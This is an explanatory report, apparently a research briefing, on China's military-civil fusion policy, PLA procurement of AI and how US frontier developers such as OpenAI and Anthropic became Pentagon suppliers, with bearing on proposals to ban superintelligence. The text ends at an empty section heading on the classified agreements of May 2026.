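# Military-civil fusion and the line between state and commercial frontier AI programs

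## What does it mean for state and commercial AI programs to overlap?

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its civilian and defence sectors so that technology, people and money move between them. Its stated aim is to make the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, a world-class military. Under the policy, the PLA buys from civilian firms as well as state-owned arms makers. The United States has no policy of that name, but its armed forces also buy artificial intelligence from the companies that sell chatbots to the public, and some of those companies' models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

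Both arrangements blur the line between what a company does and what a state does, which lawmakers usually take for granted. How much this matters depends on the rule. Lawmakers can regulate advertising in chatbots without considering the army, but they have to consider it if they ban anyone from building AI beyond a certain power. An army could pay for the banned system, and the engineers who build it may be the same people who would build it for a company.

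### Frontier models, weights and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a letter, writing software or operating a computer. A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic in the United States.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a frontier model. The model is a neural network, made of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and a big model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. An algorithm sets these weights during training. Developers feed the network an enormous number of examples, and whenever its output is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly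 to reduce the error. The first and largest stage of training, pre-training, gives the model its broad knowledge and lasts weeks or months. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights with smaller and more carefully chosen material, to suit the model to a particular job or to make it decline certain requests.

Inference is the use of a finished model. A student or a soldier types a question, and chips run it through the model's weights to produce an answer, without changing the weights. People who want to halt the advance of AI aim mainly at training because it produces more capable models. But the distinction between training and inference is less clear than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have lately got much of their improvement from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they are used.

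Training a model produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further without paying to repeat the months of pre-training.

Pre-training takes thousands of specialised chips because it requires so many arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the same report on the legal blog Inside Privacy. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so a single chip would need more than 3,000 years for a run of that size. Thirty thousand chips running in parallel at full speed could finish in about 39 days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

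*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000. At that rate, thirty thousand cost more than $900 million. Few buyers can afford such a cluster, and it is hard to hide, so people who design limits on AI favor counting chips. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed by letting developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, and Bengio and colleagues describe methods for spreading one training run over several data centers.

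### What a state can be to a developer

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. The Global Positioning System began in the US Department of Defense and is now in ordinary phones. Frontier models have mostly moved from civilian to military use, and they did not have to be designed for it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the US military's uses of Claude, which Anthropic also sells to businesses. Much military work is also office work. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's military users, who says most of the work is in routine areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting.

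A state's simplest relationship with an AI developer is that of a customer. At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon announced military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, on its internal platform GenAI.mil. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the platform already had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million. A customer can negotiate terms or choose another supplier, but the company has usually already decided what to build.

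A research partner helps make that decision. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company, then called xAI, to help it develop ways of using AI in national security missions. Amodei writes that Anthropic also offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

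States also regulate AI developers, and the rules apply whether or not the government buys anything from them. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues found that most such practices were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legally required.

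A state acts as commander when it orders a company to do something. The US government came close to this in February 2026. Amodei says the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei is a party to the dispute, but the German broadcaster DW also reported a threat to use the act, citing people familiar with the talks. DW describes the act as a Cold War measure that gives the president power to control domestic industry in the supposed interest of national defence.

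Finally, a state can own all or part of a developer. China has long had state-owned military suppliers, but state ownership of AI companies is a new idea in the United States. President Donald Trump raised it publicly in June 2026, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution," according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea of giving US sovereign funds a five percent stake in each leading AI company. Neither man was describing a completed deal. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode from July 2026, treats the idea as part of a fast-growing government portfolio of stakes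 in private companies.

A developer can deal with the same government in several of these roles within a year. Anthropic was a development partner in July 2025, and it was supplying the Pentagon's classified networks when the government threatened it with compulsion seven months later. The differences matter to rule-makers because responsibility depends on the developer's role. If an army buys a finished product, the company decided to create it. Under a development contract, the army and the company share that decision, and a company under orders may have had no choice.

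### The same lab, the same chips, the same model

State and commercial programs can meet in three places, and they can share one of these without sharing the others.

State and commercial AI programs may share a lab. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all sell AI to the public, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists all three among the companies that have agreed to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. A rule for private companies therefore also covers the military's suppliers, unless it contains a military exemption, a clause that excludes armed forces or military purposes. Such an exemption is awkward to apply inside one company, because a researcher who learns how to train a stronger model while working on an exempt project will still have that knowledge when working on a commercial one.

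State and commercial programs may share chips. The other names on DefenseScoop's list include Nvidia, which designs the chips, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which rent out computing power to anyone who can pay. Nobody can tell from a chip whether it belongs to a bank or an air force, and a chip that runs models can generally also help to train one. This matters most for verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more computing capacity than that of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. If armies could keep large clusters that inspectors may not enter, the inspectors could count every civilian chip correctly and still miss an important training run on military chips.

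State and commercial programs may also share a model. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that the classified agreements would give military users "the same capabilities civilians have in their everyday lives". The military's copy sometimes differs from the commercial one. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, used a freedom-of-information lawsuit to show that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, writes of "military-tuned" frontier models. A developer can usually make such changes in post-training, or in the software around the model, without a new pre-training run.

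If the military uses adapted versions of commercial models, a limit on commercial training also limits the models it will get next, even where the law explicitly exempts the military. Conversely, if only the military is allowed to train above the limit, the company that makes the model may still keep a copy of the model file or reuse the training method.

### The call for a prohibition

These questions are of wider interest because some people want to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition that would last at least until most scientists agreed that the work would be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.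 Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the famous names, but the signatories also include Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior post in the US armed forces.

The Statement is very short, and its supporters read it differently. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell is quoted as saying that it is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Hardin also defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the preamble to the Statement uses "essentially all". A model that beat every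 human at two-thirds of such tasks would meet the first definition but not the second.

The Statement does not specify whom the prohibition would bind. The same institute's 2023 open letter called on "all AI labs" to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. The Statement's 2025 preamble says that leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence, but the demand itself mentions neither companies nor governments.

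A legislature could restrict the companies in its own country and leave its armed forces free. Governments could instead agree by treaty to restrict themselves and control the companies on their territory. Scher and colleagues take this broader approach in their draft treaty because, they argue, stopping the race requires coordination among "all relevant companies and governments". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill on the subject in the US Congress. A ban on companies alone is politically attractive because armed forces don't have to give anything up, but it works only if someone can tell whether a given training run belongs to a company or the state.

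Suppose a private lab trains a very large model, well above whatever limit the ban sets, under a classified military contract. The lab's employees write the code and supervise the run. The army pays, sets the requirements and supplies secret data, and a cloud company owns the chips.

Parts of this imagined case are close to real plans. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing ways for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the training would take place in accredited data centers on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see any of it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that these would be separate versions, specifically for military use.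 The division of labour is the same as in the imagined case, but further training of an existing model is a much smaller undertaking than a new frontier run, and the Pentagon intended to try it on unclassified data first.

When a company trains a model under a military contract, it may be unclear whether the training run is the company's act or the state's. If it is the company's, a ban on training by companies forbids it, and the army loses a supplier it expected to keep. If it is the state's, the run is lawful, and any lab with such a contract can avoid the ban.

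## What is China's military-civil fusion strategy, and how much commercial AI does it bring to the army?

Since 1978, Chinese leaders have tried to connect their arms industry with the rest of the economy. At first they mainly wanted arms makers to help the civilian economy. Now they mainly want the civilian economy to help the military, because private companies have become good at things the army needs, including AI.

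### From Deng's factories to Xi's commission

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to Deng Xiaoping's civil-military integration. Deng encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, both to boost the economy and to make the arms makers more efficient.

The army kept buying from the same state conglomerates. In the 1990s and 2000s, civilian firms struggled to raise the money or build the skills that defence work required, according to *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Corruption and familiarity also seem to have kept some senior officers loyal to state suppliers when a private firm may have had a better product.

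Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion in 2007. Officials under Hu studied how other countries, including the United States, combined civilian and military resources. Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012, made fusion a national strategy and in 2017 set up a central commission to oversee it. That October, the Communist Party added the strategy to its constitution, in a list that also includes rural revival and sustainable development.

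AI is a small part of military-civil fusion, which also covers logistics, infrastructure, wartime mobilisation and other technology. Weinstein (2021), in testimony to a US congressional commission, called the strategy "a holistic approach to national development". CNAS interprets Xi's creation of a central commission for fusion as a sign that decades of reform had stalled, rather than as a sign of strength.

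### A policy that changed its name

Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) don't know why, but they see no change in what Beijing wants from its defence sector. One guess is that the term had become a liability abroad, because by 2020 senior US officials were citing military-civil fusion to justify visa bans and restrictions on Chinese companies.

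The government's current five-year plan, released in March 2026, replaces the term "military-civil fusion" with "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". That is the subject of Chapter 56, which does not contain the words "military-civil fusion" in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Xi had already used almost the same replacement phrase in October 2017, in a report to the party congress that put fusion into the party constitution.

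In Chapter 56, the government promises to coordinate military and civilian planning, share resources between the two sectors and "improve the channel for military adoption of frontier science and technology achievements" from civilian sources. Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* compares the chapter with its predecessors and treats it as the fusion chapter under another title. Most of the chapter repeats earlier plans. Its additions include a process for the military to submit its requirements and "green channels", which are fast tracks for moving civilian technology into the armed forces, a process Chinese planners call spin-on.

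So anyone who searched official documents for the old term would conclude that the policy was fading, and would be wrong.

### How the policy works

For decades, only state-owned defence companies could compete for most major weapons contracts, and the PLA usually approached a single supplier. Since 2015 it has posted more of its requests on public websites, where other companies can see them and bid. Many of these contracts are small, but a company that delivers on one may be invited to bid for work the PLA does not advertise. Registered military suppliers also get subsidies and can earn higher profit margins than in the crowded civilian market.

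Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker that opened in 2016, is the kind of company the reformers hoped for. Its founder had been a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in the company. It sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001, which has since flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call the sale one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system.

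A firm needs a certificate to develop or produce advanced weapons, and only about 1,000 private companies had one in 2016. That figure excludes suppliers whose work does not require the certificate. Companies must also meet secrecy requirements, and those with foreign investors, even from Hong Kong or Macau, could not get the necessary licences when Kania and Laskai wrote. This is an obstacle for large internet companies with shareholders around the world. The security company Qihoo 360 moved its stock market listing from the US to China, apparently to prove its loyalty.

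**Investment funds.** Between 2015 and the start of 2021, state bodies and private investors set up more than 35 funds for companies involved in fusion, with a planned total of over $68.5 billion. That total may overstate the real investment, because CNAS found signs that some funds did not spend everything they raised and that some may have claimed more than they had. It is also unclear how much of the money went back to the state-owned arms industry.

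Seven public universities, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, have long worked closely with the PLA. Several hundred others take military money, teach military students or do defence research. Some of these are leading civilian centres of AI research, such as Tsinghua University, which won a contract for software that generates virtual targets for testing drones.

Some of these ties are hard to spot from abroad. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by their links to the defence sector. McFaul and colleagues checked the 51 universities that had won at least two AI-related military contracts. The institute rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and the other eight were not on its list. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles make sense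 of their surroundings.

**Shared standards.** A civilian manufacturer has to redesign its product before it can sell to an army whose equipment follows different specifications. In the new five-year plan, the government promises to make military and civilian standards compatible and to ensure that all major infrastructure meets defence requirements. Tang notes that earlier plans contained the same commitments, so the work is evidently unfinished.

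**Legal duties.** Kania and Laskai searched for a law requiring companies in China to share their technology with the military and found none, although Mike Pence, as US vice president, said companies must do so "by law and presidential fiat". The constitutional amendment that the investor Peter Thiel had cited was to the Communist Party's constitution, which binds only party members. China's legislature had a draft law on fusion in 2018 but had made little progress with it by 2020.

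However, Article 11 of the 2015 National Security Law gives all citizens, companies and other organisations broader "duties and obligations to safeguard national security". The National Intelligence Law and the Cybersecurity Law contain similarly vague provisions. Officials could interpret these provisions broadly enough to cover a demand for technology, and in an extreme case they would not need a law. A Chinese company has much less recourse than Anthropic, which could argue its case in public and in court when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it.

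Even so, some Chinese companies have resisted government requests for data. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi stalled, then handed it over on paper, which made it far less useful. Tencent and Alibaba initially refused to give customer data to the central bank. CNAS concludes that fusion relies more on incentives than on coercion, partly because a modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and no government can get that many companies to work together by threatening them.

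This argument is persuasive for fighter jets but weaker for AI models, because a company could hand over the weights of a finished model in a day. The state would still need willing engineers to train the next model, but it could take the current one by force.

### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts?

Until recently there was little data on this. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They started with a long list of Chinese keywords, then used a keyword filter and a language model to check whether each notice was about AI. When the two disagreed, a person decided.

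The broad definition covered language models, image recognition, drones, virtual reality training, data collection, and any hardware that "may incorporate" AI. Many of these purchases are unrelated to frontier models.

The notices list 3,789 organisations as bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that won two or more. They classified companies that reported being owned by the state as state-owned enterprises and all other companies as nontraditional vendors. They put universities and most research institutes in a separate category. They did not classify the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract.

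| Organisations with two or more contracts | Number | Contracts | Recorded value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

(The averages cover only contracts with a published price. The contract count for state-owned enterprises is an estimate from their total value, their average and the share of their notices that gave a price.)

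Nearly three-quarters of the repeat winners were nontraditional vendors, and they won more contracts than either of the other groups, which is the finding people usually quote. But state-owned enterprises won about 63 percent of the recorded contract value, compared with 26 percent for nontraditional vendors. Eleven of the top 15 suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of military radar and other electronics, won 90 contracts, while iFlytek Digital, the most successful nontraditional vendor, won 20.

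iFlytek Digital also shows how loose the category is. It belonged until 2021 to iFlytek, a speech recognition company that helped build Chinese government surveillance systems and is on a US trade blacklist. iFlytek then sold its shares, but the new owners turned out to include iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues call the company nontraditional because it does not report a state owner, and they expect that many of the others have informal or hidden ties to the state. "Nontraditional" therefore shouldn't be read as "independent".

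Most of these vendors are small, and two-thirds opened after 2010. Of the 214 firms with less than $10 million in registered capital (the sum shareholders have committed to invest), all but six were nontraditional vendors. They tend to sell specific products. JOUAV, a listed drone company, won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment. PIESAT, which works with satellite data, won a $572,622 contract for a system to analyse large datasets with AI.

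The sums are tiny by military standards. The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces. At the price Scher and colleagues give for Nvidia's H100 chips, the average contract would buy about eight. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands, so the PLA isn't using these notices to get frontier models trained.

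The PLA published 1,039 of these notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent, though the study gives it as 16 percent. Their total value rose by 12.5 percent. A batch of notices from early 2023 is missing, so the two full years can't be compared.

McFaul and colleagues also find the success rates somewhat encouraging. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they appear to have bid for, about the same as research institutions (61 percent) and state-owned enterprises (63 percent). If state firms were favored, one would expect a larger gap. But each notice names at most three bidders, so the data omit many losing bids. If small private firms finish below third more often than other bidders, their real success rate is lower than it appears.

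### What the army asks for

A contract award identifies the seller but often describes the product only vaguely. The PLA's requests for proposals, which it publishes before choosing a supplier, contain more detail. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. They used a language model to translate the requests and extract the main facts, then read a large subset themselves. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

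Many of the requests they found were for software to handle information. The PLA wanted to combine data from satellites, drones, sonar and cameras and use it to find ships and submarines. It also asked for systems that would follow the news and social media and predict unrest or political crises, and for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Chinese commanders have a particular reason to want software that helps with decisions, since the PLA doubts its own officers' judgement.

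Other requests were for deepfake tools. One unit wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio and text in at least ten languages and swap people's faces in videos. Another asked for portable equipment for use in Tibet.

Probasco and colleagues think the PLA published these requests at least partly to reach companies it had not worked with before. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets, and many had deadlines only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was trying out ideas and expected some to fail.

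Yet many of the requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years. This rule excludes the kind of start-up a government would want if it were looking for new ideas in AI. The PLA does not always apply the rule, and it has asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

Both datasets leave out classified contracts, so they may well overstate the share of the PLA's AI work that goes to nontraditional vendors. If the PLA uses public notices to find new suppliers, new suppliers will be common among the winners. Classified work goes to organisations with the right clearances, which established state firms are more likely to have. Nobody outside the Chinese government can check the overall share.

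The notices also don't show whether the products worked or whether any soldier used them. A request is evidence only that some unit wanted a product, and an award that a company agreed to supply it. Probasco and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the military adopted the products. Other researchers can't easily check their reading of the requests, because the originals are no longer online and the study does not identify them individually.

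### DeepSeek, Qwen and other commercial models

DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are closer to what this report means by frontier developers than a drone maker is. Both have released model weights that anyone can download, so the PLA can use those models without a contract or consent from either company.

The PLA often pays outside contractors to set up AI models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, searched a PLA procurement website and found dozens of documents from a six-month period in which the PLA requested tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies had won most of the contracts. One of the biggest winners was 100 Trust, a computer company from Shanxi province that sells servers built mainly around Huawei processors. It has permission to work on classified projects, so it can compete with state-owned firms for sensitive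 work.

Dozens of documents is a small number for a website that carries about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that referred to Qwen, according to its report in the Taipei Times (2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese defence ministry did not respond to questions about military use.

Later research gives Alibaba a larger role. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber operations training ground with DeepSeek and other models built in and functions including "intelligent attack". In August, another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, answer questions and analyse flight paths. The PLA also requested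 a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

One indication of the scale is a PLA laboratory's request in May 2025 for sixteen H100 chips, which US law bars from sale to China, to run research with a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set a very strict cap on computing power, but sixteen H100s are just within its limit for unmonitored chips, so the laboratory could still do this work.

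Recorded Future (2025), a US company that studies security threats, judged that the PLA had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models early that year and was likely using them for intelligence work. The second judgement rests on a Chinese defence contractor's claim to have supplied such a system, and contractors have a commercial interest in making such claims. Cheung and Lau cite stronger evidence for one use. A senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighter jets, said publicly that the institute's team was using DeepSeek in its research. Using a chatbot for aircraft research is very different from using a model to pick targets.

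Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful the models are. Some at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology argue that DeepSeek needs less energy and computing power than its American rivals, and could help commanders understand radar and satellite signals more quickly. Others complain about unstable answers, including overly aggressive choices of targets, and about tests too small to prove much. Some also worry that an enemy could study or tamper with openly available software. These objections are sensible, and they suggest that in 2025 the PLA was still deciding what to do with language models.

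Chinese military researchers also use American commercial models. Another Reuters investigation, published in The Citizen as *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, covered more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. It found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This technique, called distillation, lets a developer pass some of a stronger model's abilities to another model without access to the stronger model's weights. Military-civil fusion can't explain this, because neither company is part of that strategy.

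McFaul and Bresnick write that, as far as they know, China's best models come from commercial labs and not from the government. This matters more for a ban on superintelligence than the number of contracts. The public evidence shows the PLA running and adapting models that companies had already trained for the civilian market, with no sign that it was training a frontier model of its own or paying a lab to train one. A secret program could exist, but the PLA's interest in the public models would be a little strange if it already had something much better.

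### How well does fusion work?

US officials in Donald Trump's first term often spoke as though fusion were complete. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, told an audience in Silicon Valley that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". If that were true, the distinction between commercial and military AI would be meaningless in China, and a treaty that relied on it would be useless.

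A more careful case for taking the policy seriously is that China's government can direct huge sums to favoured industries for years and put pressure on companies in ways that a democratic government can't. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a US congressional commission that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and overtake the United States. Two years earlier, Kania and Laskai had argued that it was still "primarily aspirational". The two positions are compatible, because a policy can fall well short of its aims and still do a rival some damage.

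Sceptics point first to how few companies took part. Chinese experts estimated that less than 1 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did defence-related work in 2010. By 2019 the estimate was 2 percent, and most of those companies had supporting roles. Large state-owned firms had monopolies to protect, secrecy rules were a burden, and most technology companies could earn more from civilian customers. Companies with business abroad also risked damaging their reputations.

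Some of these problems have lasted. In 2019 the PLA's own newspaper warned that private participation was slow in some regions and had stalled in others. Six years later officials were still trying to simplify supplier certification. Tang sees the new plan's "green channels", or fast tracks, as another hint of trouble, since a government needs them less when the normal process works. But Tang also says recent purges of senior officers and new, more specific regulations could make the next five years go better than the last.

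CSET's figure is compatible with the sceptics' 2 percent figure because they measure different things. The 2 percent figure is the share of private high-tech companies that work for the military, while CSET's is the share of the military's repeat AI suppliers that report no state owner. China has so many technology companies that 243 of them can make up most of those suppliers even though hardly any of the rest work with the military.

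The figures also can't show whether Beijing's promotion of fusion caused these trends, as McFaul and colleagues acknowledge. An unusually large number of the vendors, 73, opened between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was pushing fusion hard. But Chinese technology companies were booming anyway, and an army that wants drones and speech recognition would tend to buy from the companies that make them even without a fusion strategy. Separating the two explanations would require comparable data from before the reforms, which nobody has published.

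On the public evidence, the sceptics seem to be right about fusion as a system. China has not merged its military and civilian economies, and state-owned firms still get most of the money. But most of the barriers the sceptics describe don't apply to language models, so the PLA can benefit from commercial ones even if fusion fails. An army unit can download DeepSeek's weights whether or not DeepSeek has the supplier licence that matters so much to a missile maker. Foreign shareholders might keep Alibaba out of a secret project, but they can't stop a PLA laboratory from running Qwen.

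Chinese officials and scholars have long seen the United States as the country that does military-civil fusion best. They study its defence research agencies and the government's links with universities and technology companies, and they use the same Chinese term for the American system. In early 2021, when Kania and Laskai were writing, Amazon and Microsoft were fighting over a Pentagon cloud computing contract, while China's internet companies mostly kept their military work quiet.

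## How did US frontier developers become military suppliers?

While Amazon and Microsoft competed for the Pentagon's cloud business, two of the leading AI developers had rules against much military work. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. Google had ruled out surveillance and any technology whose main purpose was to injure people. OpenAI dropped its ban in 2024 and Google did the same in 2025, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

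OpenAI kept a narrower rule for a while. *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (Breaking Defense, 2025) quotes a company official saying in June 2025, when OpenAI won the large Pentagon contract, that its policies still prohibited "the development or use of weapons". By September 2026, the uses that OpenAI told Biddle it restricted were mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Software that suggests targets to an officer, who then decides, would probably have broken the earlier rule but may well be allowed under the later one.

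### Anthropic's route through Palantir

Anthropic got onto classified networks before its rivals by working with a company that was already there. In November 2024 it partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to bring Claude into secure government systems, R&D World reports. Palantir sells data analysis software and had approval for classified work. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead to this partnership. In March 2026, the models from Google, OpenAI and xAI were still not running on classified systems.

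A developer without an accredited cloud can sell to the Pentagon through a company that has one. This route exists because the Pentagon accredits the computing environment as well as the product. It gives each cloud system an Impact Level based on how sensitive the data on it may be. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers secret information. Level 7, a semi-official term, covers the most highly classified systems. Many military users first used commercial models through these other companies. In July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office said it was offering the models through an Army workspace run on software from the company Ask Sage, and through Maven, Palantir's system for analysing military intelligence (CDAO, 2025).

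### The $200 million agreements

OpenAI's June 2025 contract was the first of four. On July 14 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling. It wanted the companies to develop AI agents for combat, intelligence and office work. AI agents are programs that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision.

All four deals are prototype other transaction agreements, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*. Such agreements are binding contracts to develop something new that avoid many of the rules for ordinary government purchases. The Pentagon can sign them quickly and work out with the company what to build.

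The more than 400 pages of contract papers that Biddle obtained suggest a close working relationship between the companies and the military. The companies agreed to build tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four agreements also provide for the company and the military to share information with each other. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, 2026, lets the company place its engineers inside the armed forces, including in the combatant commands that run US operations around the world.

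The government has committed much less money than the headlines suggest. A ceiling is the most it may pay under an agreement, while an obligation is money it has legally committed. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award, which had a $200 million ceiling, it obligated $1,999,998. Breaking Defense contrasted the deal with other big Pentagon technology contracts, which often guarantee only a small part of their advertised value. But HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a contract database entry last updated on March 31, 2026, still listed total obligations of about $2 million, or 1 percent of the ceiling. By then the Pentagon had also extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027.

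Anthropic's agreement began with the same obligation of $1,999,998. Public records can lag and may omit classified work, so these figures are best read as minimums. Still, a minor US Cyber Command award in October 2025 committed $3.5 million for OpenAI to provide "AI platform training", more than the famous contract had committed.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil for unclassified work in December 2025. Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform, well before ChatGPT and Grok were added. GenAI.mil has Level 5 accreditation, and the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marines and Space Force have made it their preferred system for general AI use.

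The number of people using generative AI at the Pentagon grew quickly. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that about 80,000 people in the department were using it when the second Trump administration began. They mostly used what he called "homebrew" models, built at places such as the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Pentagon counted 1.3 million GenAI.mil users by May 1, 2026, and almost 1.7 million by the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

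The most recent figures conflict. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reported that Mazol again gave a total of 1.7 million users on September 22. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that weekly figure, again citing a senior official. The number of users in one week can't exceed the total number of users to date. Mazol's figure matches the one from July, so it was probably out of date.

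These counts may include people who logged in only once. Mazol estimates that there are about half a million heavy users, who seem to work with AI "pretty much every day". Even some enthusiasts find the platform limited. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official also complained of being unable to build agents or connect the tools to an inbox. Other users evidently can build them, because the Pentagon had counted hundreds of thousands of agents by May.

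### The classified agreements of May 2026

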